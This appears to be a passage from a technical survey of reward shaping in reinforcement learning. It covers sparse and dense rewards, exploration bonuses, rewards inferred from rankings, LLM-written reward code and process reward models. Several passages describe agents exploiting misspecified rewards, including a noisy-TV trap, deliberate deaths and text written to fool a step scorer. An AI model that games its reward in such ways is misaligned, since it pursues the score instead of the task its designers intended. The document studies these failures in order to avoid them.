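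In a small test of relabelling, the agent sees a row of bits, flips one at a time and receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. Without relabelling, Q-learning with a neural network solved rows of only up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 combinations. With relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ combinations. A novelty bonus would not help much here, because there are too many rows to visit.

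The main experiments used a simulated arm with three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 whenever the object was not at the target. The learning algorithm was DDPG, an actor-critic method, run with five random seeds. On its own, DDPG solved none of the tasks, and adding a novelty bonus helped only a little, and only on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, most reliably when the substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode. In the lifting task, however, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper.

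Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with several based on distance:

λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

where d and d′ are the object's distances from the target before and after the action. With λ = 0 the agent is paid for being close, and with λ = 1 for getting closer. None of these rewards solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling.

They suggest two reasons. The first is that the dense reward measures distance rather than success. Suppose success means getting a box within 7 centimetres of the target. Under squared distance, moving the box from 20 to 8 centimetres away removes 84% of the penalty without achieving success, while the last centimetre removes only another 4%. The second is that the reward punishes clumsy attempts. If an untrained arm pushes a box 5 centimetres in a random direction from 20 centimetres away, the average squared distance rises from 400 to 425. Until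 the arm can aim, it does better to leave the box alone, and some of the trained arms did learn not to touch it. The sparse reward doesn't discourage attempts in this way, because it penalises a bad push no more than no push.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, since the algorithm is old and the rewards were simple. It also tested distance in place of the success reward, whereas designers usually keep both. For example, *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) trained a gripper to find and lift objects buried in loose material, with the reward

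20 × [1/(d′ + 0.1) − 1/(d + 0.1)], plus 800 for retrieving the object

Because the distance terms telescope, an approach from a distance of 0.4 to 0 earns 160 in total by any route. No approach can earn more than 200, so retrieving the object is always worth at least four times as much as approaching it.

### Quick learning and good final behaviour

A dense reward can speed up learning and still lead to a worse policy. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used SAC to train a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target, with 30 runs for each of three rewards. The guiding reward was +1 inside the target and minus the distance to it elsewhere. The contact reward was +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. Episodes with these two rewards lasted 1,000 steps. The minimum-time reward was −1 per step until the arm reached the target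 and almost stopped, which ended the episode. Although this reward is given at every step, it provides no information until the episode ends, so it behaves like a sparse reward.

Learning was fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer.

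The guiding reward's weaker incentive to reach the target quickly may explain part of this. If the arm takes 100 steps to reach the target instead of 50, it loses only about 6% of its return under the guiding reward, because it still spends 900 steps at the target. Under the minimum-time reward, its total penalty doubles. On the hard version, the minimum-time policies scored higher even when Vasan and colleagues measured them by the guiding reward. The agents trained on the guiding reward had therefore failed to maximise it, and the problem was not that it had the wrong optimum. The two tasks also differed in more than their rewards, since only the minimum-time task ended at the target and required the arm to stop there.

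The same study trained four real robots from camera images with the minimum-time reward, five times each. The robots learned in roughly one to four and a half hours of experience. Before training, the researchers counted how often a random policy hit the target, aiming for at least ten hits in 20,000 steps. They could get more hits by changing the time limit. One arm averaged 13 hits with a limit of 6 seconds but fewer than 8 with a limit of 30, because long episodes let it get stuck in unhelpful positions. The robots therefore succeeded on tasks where the first reward was easy to find. The researchers also trained two robot arms with a guiding reward, and the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the guided ones.

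In other comparisons, the results vary with the task and the algorithm. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Dense reward sped up training, but agents that received −1 per step and +100 at the target reached the same final performance over five runs. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025), which trained robot hands, two standard methods learned nothing from sparse reward. With a hand-designed dense reward, they scored 0.19 and 0.38, and the second score varied widely.

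In drone racing, a small change in the task can reverse which reward works better. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, compared the usual progress reward, the reduction in distance to the next gate, with a sparser reward for passing gates and finishing laps. They trained with a variant of PPO and tested each policy in 50 simulated three-lap runs.

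| Track | Progress reward: success | Lap time | Gate and lap reward: success | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

The progress reward produced faster flying on clear tracks but failed completely when obstacles forced the drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. Without discounting, a detour doesn't reduce the total progress reward, because the drone regains what it lost on the way to the gate. But the loss comes first, and a drone that crashes during its early attempts never regains it. The failure therefore seems to come more from the difficulty of learning the detour than from a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

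Pasumarti and colleagues got the best results by training two drones against each other with the sparser reward, which gave more for passing a gate first and a lap bonus only to the leader. This policy won an average of 91% of its simulated races, including all 50 on the figure of eight without obstacles against the drone trained alone with a reward for progress. It was also the only policy to complete the figure of eight with obstacles in real flight, although each pairing flew only three real races. The reward was not extremely sparse, since a drone passed several gates in every lap.

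### Large systems that relied on shaped reward

The best-known success of hand-designed reward in games is OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. A game takes about 20,000 moves per player. OpenAI (2018) trained the team with PPO in games against itself and based the reward mostly on statistics that human players watch, such as wealth, kills and deaths. The system beat strong amateur teams in 2018, and a later version beat the world champions in 2019.

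Two adjustments kept this reward from teaching the wrong behaviour. First, the designers subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each player's, because otherwise both teams could have earned high rewards by collecting gold without fighting. Second, a setting called team spirit controlled how much each player's reward depended on the team's average instead of the player's own results. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. A low value makes it easier to identify which of a player's own actions helped, while a high value rewards sacrifices for the team.

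OpenAI also trained a one-against-one version that was rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professionals, compared with 90 for the best version with shaped reward. In self-play one side wins every game, so this reward was delayed but not rare, which may be why it worked as well as it did, though this was only one experiment. The shaped reward did not have to be perfect, since the version that beat the amateur teams had a bug in its code that gave a large penalty for reaching level 25.

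Current work on walking robots still uses weighted sums, but shorter ones. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) use fewer than ten terms and report that such rewards have often had more than 20. Their terms reward the robot for following the commanded speed, lifting its feet and staying up, and penalise extreme joint positions, crossed feet, a tilted torso and jerky movements. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, so they do not discourage its first attempts to move.

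Seo and colleagues used two actor-critic methods to train robots to walk on rough ground, despite regular pushes, in 15 minutes, with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel on one graphics card. The policies then worked on two models of real humanoid robot. The best discount factor for walking was 0.97, which gives a horizon of only about 33 steps. This is long enough because the reward measures the task at every step. They did not test rewards with more terms or sparse rewards with the same methods, so their results show that a few reward terms are enough, but not that fewer are better.

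Robots that handle objects now often start from a policy trained on demonstrations, so they succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning begins. The problem is then to keep the dense reward from outweighing the success reward. *DenseReward* (2026) scales its progress score according to the maximum episode length, which keeps the total comparable to the success reward. Adding this score to the success reward matched or improved PPO's performance.

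*AtomicRL* (2026) found that the best reward density changes during training. In its tests on long tasks, rewarding completed subtasks led to more successes than rewarding every step, at least with the paper's own learning algorithm. The step-by-step rewards helped when the robot still rarely succeeded, but later seemed to draw it towards small local gains. The method therefore steadily reduces the weight of its shaping reward during training.

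### How designers arrive at their rewards

Designers usually find a reward's terms and weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A reward tuned with one algorithm may not suit others.

They tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

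The experiment trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. In 30 repeat runs, one function kept agents fed for about 28 steps per episode with a form of deep Q-learning, but for about 3 with an actor-critic method. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 functions tested was the true score, which gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is fed.

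Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for the same grid. All but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score. Under 16 of the 30 final rewards, the best policy failed the task in at least some layouts.

The most common cause was judging each state separately. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. This ranks the four states reasonably, but an agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, and it can collect the 0.3 repeatedly by staying at the water and drinking. A walk to the food can take nine steps, with a 61% chance that thirst returns on the way and the reward drops to −1, so the best policy is to stay at the water and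 never eat.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted by the study's definition, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was only about four more fed steps per 200-step episode, so the count of 15 probably overstates how often overfitting does serious harm.

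Published rewards have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found shaping in at least 13, including rewards for staying in the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. For the eight shaped rewards they examined closely, no paper clearly separated the shaping from the task's own reward. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

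One of the researchers' checks compares a car that crashes halfway through its journey with a car that stays parked. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 4 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre journey, the car that crashes gets 5 − 4 = 1, and the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crashing car a higher total than the parked car.

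Another check is to calculate how often a car can crash before staying parked earns more reward than driving. If the car earns 1 per kilometre and loses C per crash, driving is worthwhile as long as the car averages more than C kilometres between crashes. With a penalty of 20, the break-even point is one crash every 20 kilometres. A designer who wants at most one crash every 500,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 500,000. By the researchers' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

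These papers date from 2020 or earlier, so the counts may not describe current practice. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. The closest it found was Knox and colleagues' list of eight checks, which the review describes as impractical to apply by hand to complex driving.

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small, since an untrained agent crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, much as Seo and colleagues later did with their penalties for walking robots.

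## Dense rewards produced automatically: novelty, examples and language models

A program can compute a reward from a record of where the agent has been, from examples of better and worse attempts, or from a description of the task in words, so the designer doesn't have to tune one by hand.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. A common choice is

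bonus(s) = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. Suppose a corridor agent in room 8 has left the corridor 100 times and has never entered room 9. The wrong door then earns a bonus of about 0.1 and the right door earns 1, so the agent gets guidance long before it first reaches the far end. The bonus also fades without any intervention, to 0.01 after 10,000 visits.

*Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) proves how much a count bonus can reduce the number of steps a learner needs in a chain with a reward at one end. With 20 states on the reward's side of the start and 40 on the other side, the paper's simplified learner needs at least 524,288 steps on average without the bonus and 1,240 with it. The first figure is so high largely because of how that learner behaves. Mistakes in this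 chain are reversible, so an agent that moved left or right at random, with equal probability, would reach the reward after about 1,300 steps.

Plain counting fails in a video game, where almost every screen is new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count, which comes from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let ψ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and ψ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), and solving for N gives

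N = ψ(1 − ψ′)/(ψ′ − ψ)

If a model raises a screen's probability from 2/100 to 3/101, the screen therefore has a pseudo-count of 2. A screen the agent has never seen can also have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

With count bonuses, an agent may use up the bonuses along one route, turn to another, and forget how to return to the edge of what it had explored. *MADE* (Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2021) makes the bonus proportional to 1/√(N × B), where N counts all visits and B counts only recent ones. An action that the agent has tried 100 times, but only once recently, then has a bonus about seven times as large as if 50 of those tries were recent. In MiniGrid worlds, agents with this bonus needed between a half and a fifth as much experience as the best earlier method.

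Prediction error can also measure novelty. A network f predicts the features φ of the next observation from the current observation x and the action a, and the bonus is its squared error:

bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The prediction error is usually large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the network learns. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with this bonus as their only reward. The agents scored higher than random play in 70% to 75% of the 48 Atari games, depending on the features used. In Breakout, hitting more bricks produces less familiar patterns, while losing brings back the opening screen. Games may be unusually favourable to this method because their designers tend to put new things where a successful player will find them.

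### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard hard case for these methods was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps across 24 rooms on the first level. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a bonus that does not involve predicting the future. A target network f with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to copy its output on the observations the agent has seen:

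bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The copy is poor for unfamiliar observations, so its error roughly measures novelty. The table gives average scores at the end of training, alongside the best earlier result.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation | 400 |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Best earlier method, with pseudo-counts | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
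| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 |

This was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run passed the first level and scored 17,500.

The method treated the two kinds of reward differently. The bonus return continued after a game over, because an agent that lost all future novelty by dying would avoid risky jumps into new rooms. The task return stopped at a game over, because otherwise the agent could have collected an early reward, died deliberately and repeated the process.

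Long training also contributed to the high score, since most of the experiments used about two billion frames of play. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gave several bonuses to the same strong agent and found that the older pseudo-counts matched the newer ones, reaching about 5,000 points within 200 million frames. That comparison left out the other techniques Burda and colleagues had combined with their bonus. Among other games, random network distillation greatly improved scores on Venture and Private Eye, made no consistent difference on Gravitar or Solaris, and never found a positive reward on Pitfall.

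Even on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rarely completed the first level. The level has six locked doors but only four keys, and opening a door uses up a key. The last room is behind two of these doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus handles short-term choices but not plans that depend on decisions made far apart in time.

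### Held by random noise

The score of 400 in the table is an example of a prediction bonus failing. The game in these tests sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across. The two rooms look very different, so the prediction error there, and therefore the bonus, stayed high, and the trained agent moved back and forth between them.

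Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random static and never looks away. A coin toss has the same effect. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however many tosses the agent has seen. In the large-scale study, a television that the agent could control drastically slowed learning in a maze, though some agents eventually recovered.

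According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy-TV problem appeared in 1991, soon after the first prediction-error bonus, and the first proposed remedy was to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself. Pure noise then produces no reward, because the predictions never improve. But measuring the improvement takes a lot of computation in large networks. A later remedy predicts only those features of the observation that the agent's actions can affect. This fails if the agent can affect the noise, for example with a remote control for the television.

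Random network distillation avoids the coin-toss trap because its target is a fixed function of the current observation. The agent sees heads or tails, and the second network soon learns the right output for each. But *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) points out that the network may never learn the target function if the random images it sees are varied enough, which may leave the agent stuck.

### When a bonus changes the best policy

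Suppose room 1 of the corridor has a noisy television that gives a bonus of b for every step the agent watches it. At γ = 0.99, watching forever is worth b/(1 − γ) = 100b, while reaching the far end is worth 0.83, so watching is the best policy if b is above about 0.008. A count bonus would eventually fall below that level, but the bonus for unpredictable noise stays constant.

A novelty bonus can also persist without a source of random images such as a noisy television. Once agents trained with random network distillation had collected all the rewards they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, they often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser beams. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments stayed rare in the agents' experience and therefore novel.

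The simplest remedy is to multiply the bonus by a weight that falls to zero during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, with the weight reaching zero halfway through training. The agent learned well at first, but its score dropped quickly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. Once the bonus is gone, the agent trains on the right reward, but it may not be able to keep learning from that reward alone.

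Another remedy is potential-based intrinsic motivation, in which the agent pays back its bonuses on the last step. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, derived it by noticing that almost any bonus already has the potential-based form. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then

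Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

which is a potential-based reward with Φₜ = −Uₜ, so only the last step needs changing. In two small grid worlds, the method kept agents from settling on a worse policy.

Discounting makes the cancelling penalty very large in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained with this method never received any task reward in Montezuma's Revenge. Cancelling each bonus one step later kept the penalties small, but the agents scored lower than with the plain bonus, probably because each penalty removed most of the guidance almost at once.

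The 2025 alternative avoids these large deductions by correcting a bonus only when it would make a worse action look at least as good as a better one. Suppose the current policy has an expected return of 1 from the task and 0.5 from bonuses, while some other action would bring 0.8 from each. That action is worse for the task but has a higher total, 1.6 against 1.5, so the method lowers its bonus by slightly more than 0.1. In 20 runs, a version that phased in these corrections scored higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038). Phasing them in helped because the value estimates used to compute them are poor early in training.

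*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests using the prediction error as the potential. The agent then receives a reward when it turns towards the television, because the error rises, and a penalty of about the same size when it looks away, because the error falls. It therefore gains nothing by continuing to watch.

### Several intrinsic rewards and one task reward

Intrinsic rewards come from the agent's own experience, not from the task. Cho and Tran's January 2026 method, intrinsic reward policy optimization, uses several of them to find places where the task's reward gives a useful gradient. It never adds a bonus to the task's reward.

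Each round starts with a base policy and makes one copy of it for every intrinsic reward. Each copy trains on its own intrinsic reward for a few updates, five in the main experiments, and so moves off in a different direction. The method then measures how much task reward each copy earns and calculates how a small change to the base policy would have changed that amount, by working backwards through the updates. The base policy moves in the direction

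Σ ωₖ ∇J(θ̃ₖ)

where J(θ̃ₖ) is the task return of copy k and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the base policy's parameters. The weights ωₖ are larger for copies that earn more. The final product is the best copy, not the base policy.

Cho and Tran illustrate this with a two-parameter example. The task's optimum is at (0, 0), and the single intrinsic reward pulls towards (0, −2). If each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance to that point, the base policy settles near (0, 1.39), because five updates from there end at (0, 0). The method still finds the task's optimum even though the intrinsic reward points away from it.

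The experiments covered nine environments, with ten runs in each. The intrinsic rewards encouraged the agent to explore its surroundings widely. The method reached the highest final performance in seven environments, and one or two alternatives matched it in the other two. A newer form of random network distillation hardly improved on PPO in four environments and learned nothing in a task with a robot arm. When random rewards replaced its intrinsic rewards, the method did worse in one maze and about equally well in another.

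The method can only find policies that a few intrinsic updates can reach from some base policy. It also gets no useful gradient until at least one copy receives some task reward. Simpler algorithms learned faster at first in several environments, although they often performed worse by the end. Eight of the nine environments involved moving through rooms or mazes, where spreading out is an obvious way to find the goal, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of task.

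### Rewards inferred from ranked attempts

Examples can supply information about the task that novelty lacks. In a method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a person picks the better attempt in each pair, and a network learns a reward that agrees with those choices while the policy trains on that reward. T-REX, from 2019, learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked, and its policies often do better than the best demonstration. A follow-up replaces the human ranking by training a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adding different amounts of noise, and assuming that noisier attempts are worse. Demonstrations can also provide a potential function that gives higher values to actions resembling the expert's.

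Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, apply the T-REX approach without people or demonstrations. The task's own reward ranks the agent's attempts. A network gives every step a reward, and Rᵢ is the discounted sum of these rewards over attempt i. The network's probability that attempt i is better than attempt j is

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ)/(exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

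If attempt i's total is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the ranking that the task's reward produced. Because each total is a sum over steps, the network must learn which steps distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Unlike RUDDER, which also learns step rewards from totals, this method uses only the order of the totals, not their size.

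The policy trains only on the inferred reward, and its new attempts are added to the collection the network learns from. Memarian and colleagues decided against using the inferred reward as a potential because a potential's effect can disappear as the agent learns its values.

They tested the method on six simulated walking, running and swimming robots. The environment added up the ordinary reward and delivered the total every 20 steps. Over five runs per robot, agents with the inferred reward learned faster than agents with the delayed reward on all six robots. On five, they did about as well as agents that received the original reward at every step, or better. The rewards were delayed but still frequent enough that every attempt had a score, which gave the network plenty of differences to learn from.

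### When the same ranking keeps the best policy

Memarian and colleagues prove that, when actions have fixed effects, two reward functions have the same best policies if they rank all possible attempts in the same order. In such an environment, the value of an action under the best policy is the return of the best attempt that begins with it. Two reward functions that produce the same ranking therefore have the same best first action.

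The proof fails if outcomes are random, because ranking attempts does not establish how much better one is than another. Suppose a safe action always returns 0.5, while a gamble returns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The safe action is better, since the gamble averages only 0.4. An inferred reward could preserve the order of the outcomes while giving the safe action a total of 0.1, a winning gamble 1 and a losing gamble 0. The gamble would still average 0.4, but it would now look better than the safe action.

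The condition is also strict, because it covers ties and unfinished attempts. Under rule 1, an agent that has passed one door and an agent that has passed seven both have a total of 0. A reward that ranks attempts the same way must also give them equal totals, so it can't reward any door before the last. For a reward that only marks success, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to the dense rewards that would be most useful. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence for the method is that it worked on these robots.

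Before the first success, every attempt earns the same return, so the network has nothing to learn from. Devidze and colleagues therefore combine a count bonus with an inferred reward, although they infer theirs by estimating how it would change the agent's task return. The bonus helps the agent find its first successes, and the inferred reward helps it repeat them. In their tests on two small navigation tasks and one that required choosing the right key, the agent learned better with both than with either alone.

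Those tests also included distracting rewards of 0.01, compared with 1 for the goal. When the key task contained these distractions, the inferred rewards without a bonus did worse than no shaping. An agent that has found only the distraction gives its highest rank to attempts that reach it, and the inferred reward then trains the agent to go there more often.

### Reward code written by language models

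A language model can use general knowledge about a task before the agent has attempted it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, excluding the reward function. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the position of an object or the speed of a joint. GPT-4 then wrote complete reward functions as programs, without templates or examples for the task.

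The search proceeds in rounds:

1. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A separate policy trains on each candidate that runs without errors.
3. A fitness score, such as the rate of success at the task, measures each trained policy.
4. The model receives the best candidate and a summary of its training, and writes 16 new versions.

The summary lists the fitness score and the value of each reward term at several points in training. If one term hardly changes, the model can rescale it, rewrite it or remove it. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each and considered up to 400 reward functions. This was practical only because the simulator could run thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics card.

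The Eureka paper compares the method's rewards with those written by the researchers who created the tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka's rewards were better on 83% of 29 tasks. In the detailed results, they matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure appears to include ties. The average improvement was 52% on a scale that measures progress beyond training on the fitness score alone.

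The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka had the advantage of choosing its winner from hundreds of candidates by the same score used in the comparison. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which reduces the effect of a lucky training run but not the advantage of such a long search. The results therefore show that the whole search can beat an expert's reward. The rewards GPT-4 wrote in the first round were, on average, worse than the human ones.

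Removing the summary of the individual terms from the feedback between rounds lowered the average score on the nine tasks by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates also worked better than one round of 32. When the search started from a human reward, the result was better than both that reward and the one Eureka found without it on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which quantities matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

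In a harder test, a simulated hand had to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then trained on the spinning sequence with the same Eureka reward. It completed many spins in a row, while a policy trained only on the spinning sequence did not complete one. The reward was therefore not enough without training on an easier task first.

The fitness score is the weak point because it alone determines which candidates are selected. If every candidate scores zero, there is no basis for choosing between them. If the score omits something the designer wants, the search may favour a reward that omits it too. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve, and this description replaced the automatic summary. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one trained with the best automatic reward, but a large majority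 of 20 people preferred its steadier gait.

Eureka used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Current models write much better code, so their first drafts are probably better too, but they would still need a fitness score that measures the right thing. Unlike the 2026 methods that turn a model's judgements into potentials, Eureka doesn't guarantee that its free-form rewards preserve the task's best policy, so the designer has to rely on testing the trained policies.

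## Step-by-step rewards in the training of language models

Eureka can write a reward as code because a simulator provides quantities such as speed and position. A worked solution to a mathematics problem has no such quantities, so trainers often use a second model to score it. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution once. A process reward model gives a score after each step (usually a line of text), based on the problem and the solution so far.

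### Two ways to label a step

A process reward model is a language model trained on solutions that have a label on every step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical version with three possible labels, −1, 0 and 1. The training loss counts the model's prediction only at the last token of each step.

The labels can come from people. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark the steps of machine-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For labelling, the researchers mostly picked wrong solutions that their current scorer rated highly, because each contained a mistake the scorer had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

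The scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, so multiplying favours short solutions.

Lightman and colleagues tested the step scorer by having a fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and selecting the one the scorer rated highest. The selected answer was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems, a better result than an outcome reward model or a majority vote gave. The step scorer and the outcome reward model had been trained on different data, but the step scorer kept its advantage in smaller experiments that used the same solutions for both. This work is often cited in support of step rewards, but it did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. A scorer that works well on ordinary solutions may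 still give high scores to strange text that a policy learns to write during training.

Human labels are expensive, so later work replaced them with the sampled estimates that Jia and colleagues analysed. The trainer samples several continuations from a step and labels the step with the share that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the label is 0.75. At eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations, and the labels are still rough. To distinguish a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6 by two standard errors, the trainer needs about 200 continuations from each point.

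The two kinds of label measure different things. A step that restates the question is correct but doesn't bring the model closer to the answer. An arithmetic slip is incorrect, but it barely lowers the success rate if the model usually notices and fixes it.

### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, report that process reward models with sampled labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over outcome reward models. They attribute this partly to scoring each step by the chance of success after it, rather than by how much the step changed that chance. Suppose a step in one partial solution lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, and a step in another raises it from 20% to 40%. Rewarding the success rate gives the harmful step 0.55 and the useful one 0.40, while rewarding the change gives them −0.05 and +0.20.

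This change is the advantage of the step, which Jia and colleagues later proved safe to use as a reward where the success rate itself is not. Setlur and colleagues measure it under a separate policy μ, called the prover, and add it to the outcome reward. The policy gradient then weights each step by

Q(s, a) + α A_μ(s, a)

where Q is the learner's own chance of success after the step, A_μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets how much progress counts.

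A separate prover is necessary because the policy gradient already credits each step, on average, with the learner's own advantage, so adding that advantage again only makes the update larger. The prover must also be of suitable strength. Suppose the learner succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 5% of the time after a bad one, and the prover is the same model given K attempts, which succeeds if any of them is right.

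| Prover | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best of 8 attempts | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Best of 100 attempts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

A very strong prover succeeds after either step and a very weak one fails after both, so neither helps determine which step is better. Setlur and colleagues found that moderate values of K worked best, and that a prover could improve a learner stronger than itself.

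The method rewards each step only for its own progress. If it also added the progress of later steps, the sum would telescope to the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. On average, that sum contains no more information about the step than the outcome reward does, just as exact shaping does not help REINFORCE in the corridor. But Jia and colleagues' guarantee covers the full sum, so it doesn't strictly apply to this method. A step that helps the prover but not the learner could receive too much credit.

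In experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, a trained scorer predicted the prover's progress. The method was five to six times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning from an outcome reward model, and more than 6% more accurate. It also solved some hard problems that the starting model had failed to solve even with a very large number of attempts. The method still requires sampling continuations to train the scorer.

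GRPO-VPS, a 2026 method, measures progress without a separate scorer. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), it divides a solution into segments and measures the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer at the end of each one. A segment that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.3 has made progress of 0.2. The method therefore needs training problems with a known answer whose probability the model can compute.

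### Step scores from final results

PRIME, a 2025 method, learns step scores from final results alone. It builds on an idea in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is a language model, and it scores a solution by comparing the probability it gives the text with the probability that a fixed reference model gives it:

score = log [ π_scorer(solution) / π_ref(solution) ]

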